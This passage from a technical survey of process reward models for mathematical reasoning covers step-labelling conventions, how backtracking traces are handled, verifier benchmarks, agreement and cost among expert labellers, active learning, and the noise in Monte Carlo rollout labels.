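The premise method found many more errors, but it also rejected more correct steps. Missing premises explain little of this, because accuracy on correct steps was still only 90.2% when the researchers supplied the reference premises. Accuracy dropped more on harder problems. In solutions to MATH problems with correct final answers, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%, and GPT-4o's fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. Llama 3.1 8B did worse overall on MATH with the premise method than without it (54.9% against 60.2%).

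The premise method's gain on accumulation errors comes partly from using an algorithm to trace the links between steps and find sound steps that rest on a mistake. In the baseline, the model had to recognise such steps itself. The gain on native errors is better evidence that hiding irrelevant text helps, although the method also replaced the baseline's single question with separate ones.

Premise-based labels preserve more information than the other two conventions if the user keeps the step's links as well as its verdict. If the user keeps only the verdict, "So cos 568° = cos 28°" counts as correct. A judge who sees only the premises may also miss a contradiction with another part of the solution.

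### When the solver goes back

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long working trace, then a shorter and tidier final response. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *ReasonFlux-PRM* that the traces often branch, return to earlier steps and revise assumptions, while final responses rarely do. Such revisions make the usual ways of combining step scores unreliable. Suppose a PRM scores the steps of a trace at 0.95 for a sound start, 0.1 for a mistake, 0.9 for the correction and 0.95 for the conclusion. The minimum is 0.1 and the product is about 0.08, even though the argument the model finally relies on is sound. Leaving out the withdrawn step raises the product to about 0.81.

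*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a PRM on the principle that one error makes a whole chain incorrect, but acknowledges that this fails when a solver can backtrack. It proposes treating the reasoning as a graph that the solver can edit. A new step may add, change or delete a claim, and only the graph's current state counts. The proposal is only conceptual, and a labeller would still have to decide which claims the solver has withdrawn.

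*Beyond the First Error* (2025) has a simpler rule, which labels every step in order. After a mistake, a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach, and incorrect if it builds on the mistake. Suppose the cosine solver had continued, "Wait, cos (180° − θ) is −cos θ, so I should use 360° − θ, which gives cos 152°." The false identity and the paragraph that carried on to cos 28° would still be labeled incorrect, but the correction would be labeled correct. With first-error labels, a PRM would learn nothing from the correction. Later corrections can also make labels estimated from final answers less reliable. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong step can look right if the solver repairs it afterwards.

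In DeltaBench, annotators mark separately whether each section tries a new strategy, helps to reach the right answer, contains an error, or contains a reflection (the model reconsidering its work). If there is a reflection, they also mark whether it is correct. An abandoned branch can therefore be labelled free of errors but not useful, and a mistake can keep its error label even if a later section corrects it. He and colleagues found that, on average, 27% of the sections were redundant and about 68% of the reflections were useless, meaning that they did not lead to the right answer. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, so these proportions may not hold for newer models.

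Other researchers label what a step does rather than whether it is right. The annotation rules in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) distinguish a "verify" step, where the model checks its work without leaving its current path, from a "backtrack" step, where it rejects the path and returns to an earlier point. Such labels could help a user find abandoned branches, but a model can backtrack from a correct approach, so a "backtrack" label does not show that the abandoned steps were wrong.

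Zou and colleagues trained their PRM, ReasonFlux-PRM, to score traces using a mixture of three signals: how similar a step is in meaning to the corresponding step in the final response, how good a strong language model such as GPT-4o judges the step to be, and how well the step fits with the one before it. An abandoned branch will tend to score low on similarity because the final response leaves it out. The quality judgement is meant to offset this penalty for useful steps. Similarity is a poor guide to truth, though, because a wrong step on the right topic can resemble the final response, and the final response may itself be wrong. The researchers also add a score for the whole trace, based on how often a model gets the right answer when it follows the same general strategy.

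### How well verifiers handle long traces

He et al. asked language-model judges to list all the erroneous sections in each DeltaBench trace. They scored the judges by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sections that were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong sections that were flagged), averaged over traces. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, scored 40.8, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.4. The judges did worse on longer traces. Length affected PRMs less, since they score one section at a time, but they were generally weaker, and the best one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 29.2.

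The comparison between PRMs and judges depends on how low a PRM's score must be before a section counts as wrong. He and colleagues set the cut-off one standard deviation below the average score. When they instead set it at the lowest 5% of scores, the same PRM's F1 rose to 46.5, higher than GPT-4-turbo's. They consider this figure an overestimate because the rule forces the PRM to flag a fixed share of sections. Checking only the section that the PRM scores lowest in each trace avoids the need for a cut-off. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, that section was wrong 49% of the time.

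Zou and colleagues tested PRMs indirectly, by using each one to choose 1,000 of 59,000 traces as training examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each selection. The table gives each fine-tuned model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

| How the 1,000 examples were chosen | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 67.8% |
| At random | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring the traces | 77.0% |
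| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring only the final responses | 77.8% |
| By people | 78.8% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 84.8% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that existing PRMs suit final responses better than traces. The evidence from this test is weak, because scoring the final responses instead of the traces gained only four problems out of 500. ReasonFlux-PRM's lead is much larger, but choosing good training examples is different from recognising a false step. On Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues found that ReasonFlux-PRM-7B had a balanced F1 of 22.4 for labelling steps, compared with 42.4 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Those solutions are finished proofs, not working traces, so the result does not show how well ReasonFlux-PRM finds errors in the text it was designed for.

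Newer projects use stronger models to label steps. *ReasoningLens* (2026) built a benchmark of long traces by having GPT-5.4 remove traces that already contained errors, map how each remaining trace explores the problem, and then insert new errors. This method controls the type and position of each error, but removing traces with existing errors probably also removes many in which a model makes a mistake and corrects it. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole solution so far, it classified 75.3% of steps correctly in grade-school solutions with inserted errors, but only 53.8% in solutions that had gone wrong naturally.

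*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses natural errors. Its researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, problems and traces with wrong final answers, but not the reference answers. They asked it to mark both independent errors and errors that followed from earlier ones, and to write a minimal replacement for each step that could be repaired. A second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reviewed 48 of the marked positions. It confirmed 42 (87.5%) as real errors and accepted 33 of the 42 proposed repairs.

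These results are not directly comparable with the DeltaBench scores because the traces and tests are different. The reviewer was another model from the same developer, so it may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-6 Astra. Since it reviewed only positions that GPT-6 Astra had marked, the 87.5% does not show how many errors GPT-6 Astra missed.

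## How far do expert labellers agree, and what do their labels cost?

Labellers can label the same solution differently even when they share a definition of a correct step and see the same step boundaries. They overlook mistakes, run into mathematics they don't know, and disagree about borderline cases. A project can test its labellers against answers fixed in advance, as OpenAI did for PRM800K, or have several people label the same solution, as in ProcessBench.

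### Screening the labellers: PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. They then removed the labels used for quality control and those from tasks that a labeller could not complete. This left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions in the training set, roughly a quarter fewer than they had collected.

In the first phase, labellers judged several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all of them were wrong. The alternatives often repeated one another, and the phase produced only about 40,000 labels. To streamline the work, Lightman and colleagues switched in the second phase to whole solutions, which labellers judged only up to the first negative step. They also deliberately picked solutions with wrong final answers, and the share of solutions that ended correctly fell from 85.1% in the first phase to 13.2% in the second.

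For quality control, the researchers took solutions to some problems and marked the steps that a labeller could reasonably call incorrect. Before joining the second phase, each labeller had to label 30 of these test problems and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. In each of the second phase's ten rounds, the researchers mixed another 10 to 20 test problems into the ordinary work. They removed labellers whose label quality fell too far, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

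These checks measure how often labellers agreed with OpenAI's researchers, not with each other. Two labellers who each scored 75% could disagree on up to half of the questions if they made mistakes on different ones. But 75% was only the entry requirement, so typical labellers may have done much better. Screening also selects people who follow the researchers' conventions, including ones that another mathematician might dispute.

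### Labelling each solution several times: ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. The annotators only had to find the first mistake in a solution, not solve the problem themselves. But they hesitated when they were unsure how to approach the problem, which made them slower and less accurate. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions, while still telling them to check the model's solution step by step. Unlike OpenAI, they accepted the risk that a reference solution would bias annotators towards one approach, so that the annotators could label more confidently.

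Three experts first labelled each solution. If they did not all choose the same step, or all find the solution flawless, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth expert and then a fifth, until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of solutions overall. A few of these (under 1%) were solutions that the experts had passed despite a wrong final answer, mostly to olympiad-level problems.

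The table shows how many experts it took to get three matching labels for the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. The problems get harder from top to bottom.

| Problem set | Flawed: three experts | Four | Five | Flawless: three experts | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
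| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |

Experts who agree that a solution is flawed can still disagree about which step is wrong. In a nine-step solution they can choose any of nine steps, whereas there is only one way to label it flawless. Two experts who object to the same idea but place the error one paragraph apart also count as disagreeing. The low agreement on flawed solutions therefore does not mean that experts often disagreed about whether there was a mistake.

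These percentages overstate agreement because they leave out the discarded solutions. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench. Almost none of the discarded solutions can have started with three matching labels, so the first three experts agreed on roughly 46% of all the solutions labelled.

Discarding contested solutions makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the benchmark easier than the original collection. Suppose experts contest 30% of solutions, and a verifier is right on 80% of the settled ones but would be right on only 50% of the contested ones if their correct labels were known. The verifier would score 80% on the benchmark but 71% on the original collection. Discarding can also distort error rates. If experts disagree more about flawed solutions than flawless ones, the discarded solutions are probably flawed more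 often than the rest. In that case, 51.8% underestimates the share of right-answer Omni-MATH solutions that contain a wrong step.

### Agreement on model-written proofs

Several projects have measured how often experts agree when grading whole proofs written by language models. The largest is *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), in which thirteen judges marked 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. All the judges were former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it. Two judges independently graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those.

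Dekoninck and colleagues used this figure to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability p, and their errors are independent, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p ≈ 0.05, or one wrong verdict in twenty. The estimate is too low if there are errors that all the judges miss. For example, if 5% of the proofs contained such an error, the same 90.4% agreement would mean that each judge was wrong about 10% of the time.

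Graders agree less when the scale is finer. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had five experts score 435 proofs from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme for each problem. The experts first did a practice round to align their standards. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the same scale for 48 solutions with errors deliberately inserted by people and 50 with errors inserted by a language model. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level problems, uses a scale from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution).

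| Project | Scale | Exact agreement | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Correct or incorrect | 90.4% | – |
| *IMProofBench* | 0 to 3 | 56.2% | 89.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | 0 to 7 | – | 87.5% |
| Ospanov and colleagues, errors inserted by people | 0 to 7 | 58% | 85% |
| Ospanov and colleagues, errors inserted by a model | 0 to 7 | 51% | 100% |

On these scales, experts usually give similar scores but often not identical ones. A one-point difference matters little when ranking proofs, but it could decide whether a proof passes if the pass mark falls between the two scores. Ospanov and colleagues' figures may not apply to mistakes that models make naturally, because their graders looked at inserted errors.

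None of these figures measures agreement on individual steps. Two graders can both reject a proof while objecting to different lines. The graders in *IMProofBench* also answered yes-or-no questions about each solution. Pairs of them agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 70.4% on whether there was a calculation error and 66.7% on whether there was incorrect logic. Two people answering by coin flip would agree half the time. Labelling steps depends on identifying errors like these, so the 90.4% agreement on whole proofs is probably a poor guide to how reliable step labels are.

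Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement that allows for chance. It is 0 if two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In *GTBench* (2026), which tests models on graph theory, experts graded answers to graduate-level proof questions. One pair of experts had a kappa of 0.77 when the models received a plain prompt, but 0.48 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Another pair's kappa was between 0.52 and 0.57. The 90.4% agreement in the Open Proof Corpus corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80, if the proofs with two grades were correct as often as the rest of the collection (43%).

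### Oversight, missing expertise and ambiguity

Experts may disagree because one of them missed something, because one lacked the relevant knowledge, or because the case is borderline. More checking helps with oversights and better-qualified labellers help with gaps in knowledge, but for borderline cases someone has to decide how strict to be.

In the Open Proof Corpus, a coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, a problem that clearer instructions could not have prevented. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports something similar for student proofs. Graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on 86.7% of their grades for solution quality, and when they disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error.

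Mistakes in model-written proofs can be particularly easy to miss. In *IMProofBench*, models often made just one false claim or unjustified simplification, and presented it confidently, for instance as the consequence of a "well-known result". To help judges find such mistakes, Dekoninck and colleagues had a language model, o4-mini, list possible problems in each proof without giving a verdict. The judges said the lists made them faster and more accurate. Their agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts did not change significantly after they started using the lists, which suggests that the lists did not make them defer to the model.

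Graders' lack of expertise matters more on research-level problems. Some of the second markers in *IMProofBench* didn't know that a result cited by a model existed and applied, so they judged a valid solution incorrect. The benchmark's official grades come from the people who wrote the questions, who should make this mistake less often. In the Open Proof Corpus, judges could abstain if a proof was outside their expertise, and the organisers gave undergraduate-level problems only to judges qualified to grade them.

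The clearest signs of real ambiguity come from partial credit. *GTBench* attributes much of its experts' disagreement to different views of the boundaries between levels of credit. In the study of teaching assistants, a language model often found the same mistakes as the human graders but gave a lower grade, probably because the distinction between "major" and "minor" errors is partly a matter of judgement. Such disagreements would remain even if every grader noticed every error.

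The ProcessBench counts rule out the simple explanation that experts were equally likely to disagree on every solution. Suppose each expert had the same independent chance, q, of departing from the majority label on every solution. The number of solutions needing four experts would then be 3q times the number needing three, and the number needing five would be 2q times the number needing four. For flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the first ratio gives a q of about 0.18 and the second gives 0.52, so no single value of q fits both. Experts mostly agreed about some solutions and were deeply split over others. Agreement rates cannot show whether the split came from subtle errors that many experts missed or from steps that reasonable experts judge differently.

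To find out why labellers disagree, researchers have to go back to them. If someone withdraws a label as soon as a colleague points out an error, they had overlooked it. If they change the label after seeing a reference or an explanation of the theory, they lacked knowledge. If both labellers understand the argument and still disagree, the step is ambiguous under the current instructions. Discussion alone is a weaker test, because people may compromise or defer to a senior colleague. Ma and colleagues settled their experts' disagreements by discussion, which produces a single grade but does not show that one of the original grades was a mistake.

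The coordinator's finding in the Open Proof Corpus is also limited evidence about step labels. The judges had detailed guidelines, refined in a pilot on about 300 proofs, and could pass a proof that would earn at least 5 out of 7. This leniency settles many borderline cases in advance, and the judges flagged fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain. A labeller who has to decide whether each line is sufficiently justified will meet more borderline cases.

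### How small error rates add up

Even a low error rate per step can leave many solutions with at least one wrong label. If each label has a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all the labels in a nine-step solution are right is 0.98⁹, or about 83%. If each label has a 95% chance of being right, that falls to about 63%. Labelling 95% of nine-step solutions without error would require each label to be right about 99.4% of the time.

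The effect of labelling errors depends on what the labels are for. A labeller who judges each step correctly 98% of the time would wrongly mark 17% of flawless nine-step solutions as flawed, because a single false alarm is enough. If the labeller only has to find the first error and stops there, fewer labels matter. When that error is in step 3, its recorded location depends only on the first three labels, which are all correct 94% of the time.

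Real labelling errors are unlikely to be independent. A labeller who misreads a problem may mislabel half of one solution and label the next ten perfectly. For a given error rate per step, such clustering leaves more solutions with no wrong labels, but more wrong labels in the rest.

Having several people label each step greatly improves accuracy if they make different mistakes. With three independent labellers who are each right 98% of the time, the majority label for a step is right about 99.9% of the time, and all nine labels are right in about 99% of solutions. But this takes three times as much labour, and a majority vote does not correct an error that most labellers miss.

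### What a step label costs

Annotating the 1,860 steps in Hard2Verify, an olympiad-level benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, took more than 500 hours, or at least 16 minutes per step. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through one round of labelling and three rounds of review. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took four hours.

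If the 63 minutes cover all three reviews, the total for 200 solutions is 510 hours, which matches the reported figure. If each review took 63 minutes, the total would be 930 hours, or 30 minutes per step. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the lower total, rounded to 500 hours, would cost $25,000, or about $13 per step and $125 per solution. This estimate excludes recruitment, training, the pilot study and management.

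Labels on easier problems take much less time. At 16 minutes per step, PRM800K's 800,000 training labels would have taken about 213,000 hours, more than 100 years of full-time work for one person. At 30 seconds per label, the time OpenAI's instructions allow for checking a good step, the total would be about 6,700 hours. Most of the difference comes from harder problems, a stricter standard of proof and repeated review. Developers would most like a verifier's help under these same conditions, so the labels they can collect quickly are mainly for work where they need that help least.

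Requiring experts to agree raises the cost of labelling. The figures for ProcessBench imply that each solution Zheng and colleagues kept took about 3.5 expert readings on average. If each discarded solution took five, the experts did about 5.6 readings for every solution kept, and nearly 40% of their work went into solutions that were discarded. Keeping those solutions, with all five labels, would at least have shown later users which kinds of step experts disagree about.

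### Choosing which solutions to label

Developers can reduce labelling costs through active learning, which means choosing the solutions from which a PRM will learn the most. In PRM800K's second phase, Lightman and colleagues ranked the model's solutions with their current best PRM and showed labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers, which they called "convincing" wrong-answer solutions. If a solution has a wrong answer but a high score, it contains a mistake that the PRM has probably missed. Labelling it therefore teaches the PRM more than labelling an obvious blunder, which would mostly confirm what the PRM has already learned.

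Lightman and colleagues tested this in a simulation, again using their large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more solutions to each problem. They then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the wrong-answer solutions that scored highest, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether their answers were right or wrong. The large PRM labelled these solutions, and the team trained new small PRMs on the labels.

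Lightman and colleagues compared how quickly performance rose with the number of training solutions, and estimated that active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. Performance with the largest selected set, which had 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the trend. Their best explanation is that this set made up a fifth of the available pool and so lacked diversity.

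The figure of 2.6 comes from a simulation and does not measure what OpenAI gained in the real project, where the researchers retrained the selecting PRM between rounds. When they tried retraining it in the simulation, training became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting models were no better. The estimate is also based on the number of solutions labelled rather than hours worked. Convincing solutions may take longer to check than obvious failures, and if so, the labour required falls by less than a factor of 2.6.

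The selection rule also needs a known final answer, so it cannot be used for most proofs. An alternative is to select steps with uncertain PRM scores, such as those near 0.5. This needs no answer key, but it would miss incorrect steps that the PRM scores highly, which the wrong-answer rule is designed to find.

A wrong solution that a PRM rates highly may also mislead a person. The simulated labeller was a single model that applied the same standard throughout, but human labellers would probably make more mistakes on convincing solutions than on random ones. Each missed error would train the PRM to keep accepting the kind of step it already wrongly accepts. A project that uses active learning therefore has more reason to pay for second opinions, which uses up some of the money that active learning saves.

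## Can correct final answers be turned into step labels?

Monte Carlo labelling replaces the expert labeller with a program. A language model finishes a partial solution many times, the program checks the final answers, and the number of correct answers determines the label of the partial solution's last step. The method needs a known answer, so it does not work for most proofs. Its labels can also be wrong, because they measure how likely the model is to reach the correct answer from a step, and the model can succeed from a wrong step or fail from a correct one.

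### How a rollout becomes a label

In the ProcessBench problem with cos 568°, the solver's second paragraph correctly reduces the angle to 208°. To label that paragraph, a policy receives the problem and the first two paragraphs and writes the rest of the solution, say, eight times. It samples its words with some randomness, so the continuations, called rollouts, differ. A program then compares each final answer with the known one, 152. If K of the N rollouts are right, there are two common ways to label the step:

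- The soft label is the share of right answers, K/N.
- The hard label is 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

With three right answers out of eight, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The same procedure then labels the third paragraph, starting from the first three paragraphs.

*Math-Shepherd* made the method widely known. It defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". The researchers took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs can use to judge a move by playing on from it. They sampled 15 solutions to each training problem from each of two models and removed duplicates, leaving about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. A third model, LLemma-7B, wrote eight rollouts from each step, which would be about 18 million in total if the solutions averaged five steps. The researchers trained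 their PRM on the hard labels, mainly because two possible labels fit easily into ordinary language-model training.

A PRM trained on these labels chose among finished solutions better than an ORM or majority voting did. When LLaMA2-70B wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the PRM's choices were right 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. With DeepSeek-67B, the PRM's lead over the ORM was smaller, 47.0% to 45.3%. In reinforcement learning, the PRM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for an ORM. These tests count right answers, and the labels are based on the same kind of count, so the results are little evidence of how well the PRM finds errors.

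### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Labelling every step of a ten-step solution with eight rollouts each takes 80 rollouts. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce this with an algorithm called OmegaPRM. It looks only for the first error, and it finds it by binary search:

1. Run the rollouts from the middle of a solution with a wrong answer.
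2. If at least one succeeds, treat the first half as correct and search the second half.
3. If none succeeds, search the first half.
4. Repeat until only one step is left.

In the example, a quarter of the rollouts succeed after step 4, half succeed after step 6 and none succeeds after step 7, so the algorithm places the first error in step 7. A ten-step solution needs at most four such rounds, or 32 rollouts. The saving grows with length. A 100-step solution needs seven rounds, or 56 rollouts, instead of 800.

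Luo and colleagues state openly that the search assumes no false positives or negatives. The policy must succeed at least once from every point before the first error and never from any point after it. Suppose the first error is in step 3 of ten, but one rollout from step 5 corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer. The search then treats steps 1 to 5 as correct and never returns to them. Labelling every step could also give step 3 a positive hard label, but it would record the success rate there, and a fall from, say, 0.75 to 0.25 would signal a possible error.

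Binary search may also save less than the comparison with 80 rollouts suggests. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) work forwards from step 1 and stop at the first step from which no rollout succeeds. If that is step 4, they use 32 rollouts, as many as binary search. Errors often come this early. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that a large proportion of first errors were in the first four steps of GSM8K and MATH solutions, and in steps two to six of solutions to olympiad-level problems.

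OmegaPRM also reuses its rollouts. Each one is a complete solution, so Luo and colleagues store them in a tree and run further searches on those with wrong answers. To choose the next one, they score a rollout r from a partial solution s as follows:

Q(s, r) = α^(1 − MC(s)) · β^(length of r / L)

Here MC(s) is the share of rollouts from s that succeed, α and β are constants between 0 and 1, and L sets the scale for length. The score is highest for a short rollout that went wrong from a point where the policy usually succeeds. Favouring such rollouts resembles OpenAI's choice of convincing wrong solutions for PRM800K. A second term gives priority to parts of the tree that the algorithm has rarely visited.

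Luo and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million step labels this way. Gemini Pro's success rate on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4% with weighted majority voting and a PRM trained on these labels, though voting alone would probably have produced some of that gain. Ding and colleagues found tree search too slow for large datasets because each search depends on the results of earlier ones, so the searches are hard to run in parallel. Plain Monte Carlo labelling gave them comparable results.

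### Why the labels err

A hard label is wrong when any rollout from a wrong step reaches the correct answer, or when every rollout from a correct step fails. Suppose a policy recovers from a certain wrong step 5% of the time. All eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the step gets a positive label the other 34% of the time. If the policy succeeds only 10% of the time from a correct step in a hard problem, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9⁸, so the step gets a negative label 43% of the time.

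The table shows what happens to these two steps as the number of rollouts increases.

| Rollouts per step | Wrong step labelled correct (5% success) | Correct step labelled incorrect (10% success) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 43% |
| 16 | 56% | 19% |
| 32 | 81% | 3% |
| 64 | 96% | 0.1% |

More rollouts nearly eliminate the false negatives, which come from sampling error. The policy can succeed from the correct step, but eight attempts are often too few to show it. More rollouts also make false positives more common, because the hard label marks a step correct if any attempt succeeds, and with enough attempts one will, even from an incorrect step.

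Soft labels do not have this problem. If the true chance of success from a step is q, the standard error of its soft label over N rollouts is √(q(1 − q)/N). For q = 0.5, that is about 0.18 with eight rollouts and 0.04 with 128. But the soft labels of the two steps in the table settle at 0.05 and 0.10, which are correct for this policy but don't show which step is wrong. A cut-off between them would work for this pair, but on an easier problem the same policy might recover from a wrong step 60% of the time, and no single cut-off would then separate correct from incorrect steps on both problems.

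A hard problem can produce false negatives even before the solver has done anything difficult. Suppose a solution starts by correctly restating the problem about the inverse of t modulo 23, and GPT-4's success rate stays at 5.8%. If we run eight rollouts from this step, there is a 62% chance that all of them will fail.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) deals with the sampling error. Researchers often train a PRM to match K/N as if it were the exact chance of success, although another eight rollouts could easily give a different K. If the true chance is 0.5, exactly four of eight rollouts succeed only 27% of the time. The paper therefore treats the label as a count, K successes in N attempts, which distinguishes four out of eight from 64 out of 128. This can keep a PRM from fitting noise in small samples, but the count still measures the policy's chance of success.

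That chance is the value of a partial solution, and it is useful for choosing which of several unfinished solutions to continue. But users can easily mistake it for a judgment of whether the step is correct because, as Gadetsky and colleagues point out, researchers use the name "process reward model" both for models that estimate value and for models that judge steps.

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, train one model to give separate scores estimating whether each step is correct and how likely the solution is to succeed eventually. The correctness labels come from another language model. To rank partial solutions, they add the correctness score to a weighted version of the success score. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote 512 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the combined model chose a correct solution for 63.4% of the problems,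 compared with 58.4% for a PRM trained only on correctness and 60.4% for one trained in the manner of Math-Shepherd.

Chen and colleagues also found that the model trained on correctness was better at detecting errors in early steps, while the one trained on value was better at detecting them in later steps. One likely reason is that a policy has less room to recover near the end, so a late mistake lowers the chance of success more reliably than an early one.

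### Right answers reached through wrong steps

The share of ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers that contain at least one wrong step rises with problem difficulty, from 3.5% for GSM8K to 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Each of these flawed solutions reaches the correct answer after a wrong step. If a labelling scheme counted such a solution as a rollout, every step in it would get a positive hard label, including the wrong one.

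These percentages count whole solutions, so they are not error rates for Monte Carlo labels. A flawed solution may contain only one wrong step, and a flawed rollout still produces the right label if the step it started from was correct. But the trend is a problem for the method, because false positives from flawed solutions become more likely on the same hard problems where weak policies produce false negatives.

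Zheng and colleagues gave false positives as one of two reasons why PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels did poorly on ProcessBench. Math-Shepherd's PRM had a first-error F1 of 47.9 on GSM8K but only 23.8 on Omni-MATH, where it passed 73.0% of the flawless solutions and found the exact error in 14.2% of the flawed ones. Some gap is normal because finding the exact step is harder, but a PRM trained on many false positives would show the same pattern. Their other reason was that the labels depend heavily on the model that wrote the solutions, so a PRM may not transfer to solutions by other models.

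### How often the labels match human labels

Bin Xie and colleagues measured the errors more directly in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. They used seven Qwen2.5 models to produce hard labels for steps in PRM800K's test set and compared them with the human labels. Accuracy was between 0.61 and 0.67, where flipping a coin would score 0.5. Larger models did not produce better labels. The general-purpose models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.61 to 0.63, while two models specialized for mathematics, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored about 0.66. A stronger model fails less often after a correct step, but it also reaches the correct answer more often after a wrong one.

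Some of the disagreement may come from PRM800K's labeling standard, which rejects some true steps as unhelpful or too hard to check. A policy can still reach the right answer from such a step, and the comparison then counts the positive Monte Carlo label as an error. So an accuracy of 0.61 does not mean 39% of the Monte Carlo labels are wrong about whether the step is true.

Xie and colleagues reduced the errors in two stages. First, a language model checked each successful rollout for a later step that explicitly corrected the step being tested. If there was one, the rollout counted as a failure for the tested step. In the cosine problem, a rollout that continued "Wait, cos (180° − θ) is −cos θ" and reached 152 would no longer count in favour of the false identity. The filter raised accuracy to between 0.67 and 0.71, with the largest gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 0.61 to 0.71. It misses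 rollouts that abandon a wrong step without explicitly correcting it, and it doesn't fix the labels of correct steps from which every rollout fails.

The second stage relabels the data during training. The researchers trained a PRM on the filtered labels, then compared its scores with those labels. Where the two differed by more than a threshold, they replaced the label with the PRM's score and trained again. For example, a step with label 0 and a score of 0.7 would get the new label 0.7. They did this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. This can correct a label that conflicts with the rest of the data, but it is less likely to correct a mistake repeated throughout the data, because the PRM will have learned it too.

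The table shows results for three PRMs trained on the same 128,000 solutions. The first-error F1 is an average over the four parts of ProcessBench. The best-of-8 figures are averages over four sets of problems, with solutions generated by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Training labels | First-error F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Hard labels after filtering | 44.3 | 74.7% |
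| Filtered labels with relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The repairs nearly doubled the F1. In one example, a solver looking for the prime factors of 10101 treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on plain hard labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and the fully repaired one scored it 35.8.

The best-of-8 results are less encouraging. The repaired PRM only matched majority voting, which scored 75.8% and needs no verifier. The PRM trained on plain hard labels did worse than a single answer generated by the policy without random sampling (72.7%).

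### Using the policy's success rate to clean the labels

Ding and colleagues looked for a way to tell when Monte Carlo labels can be trusted. They had four open models label ProcessBench solutions with eight rollouts per step, and compared the first step from which no rollout succeeded with the first error marked by the experts. If the model's first failed step comes before the experts' error, the model has underestimated a correct step. If it comes after, or the model finds no error in a flawed solution, the model has overestimated a wrong step.

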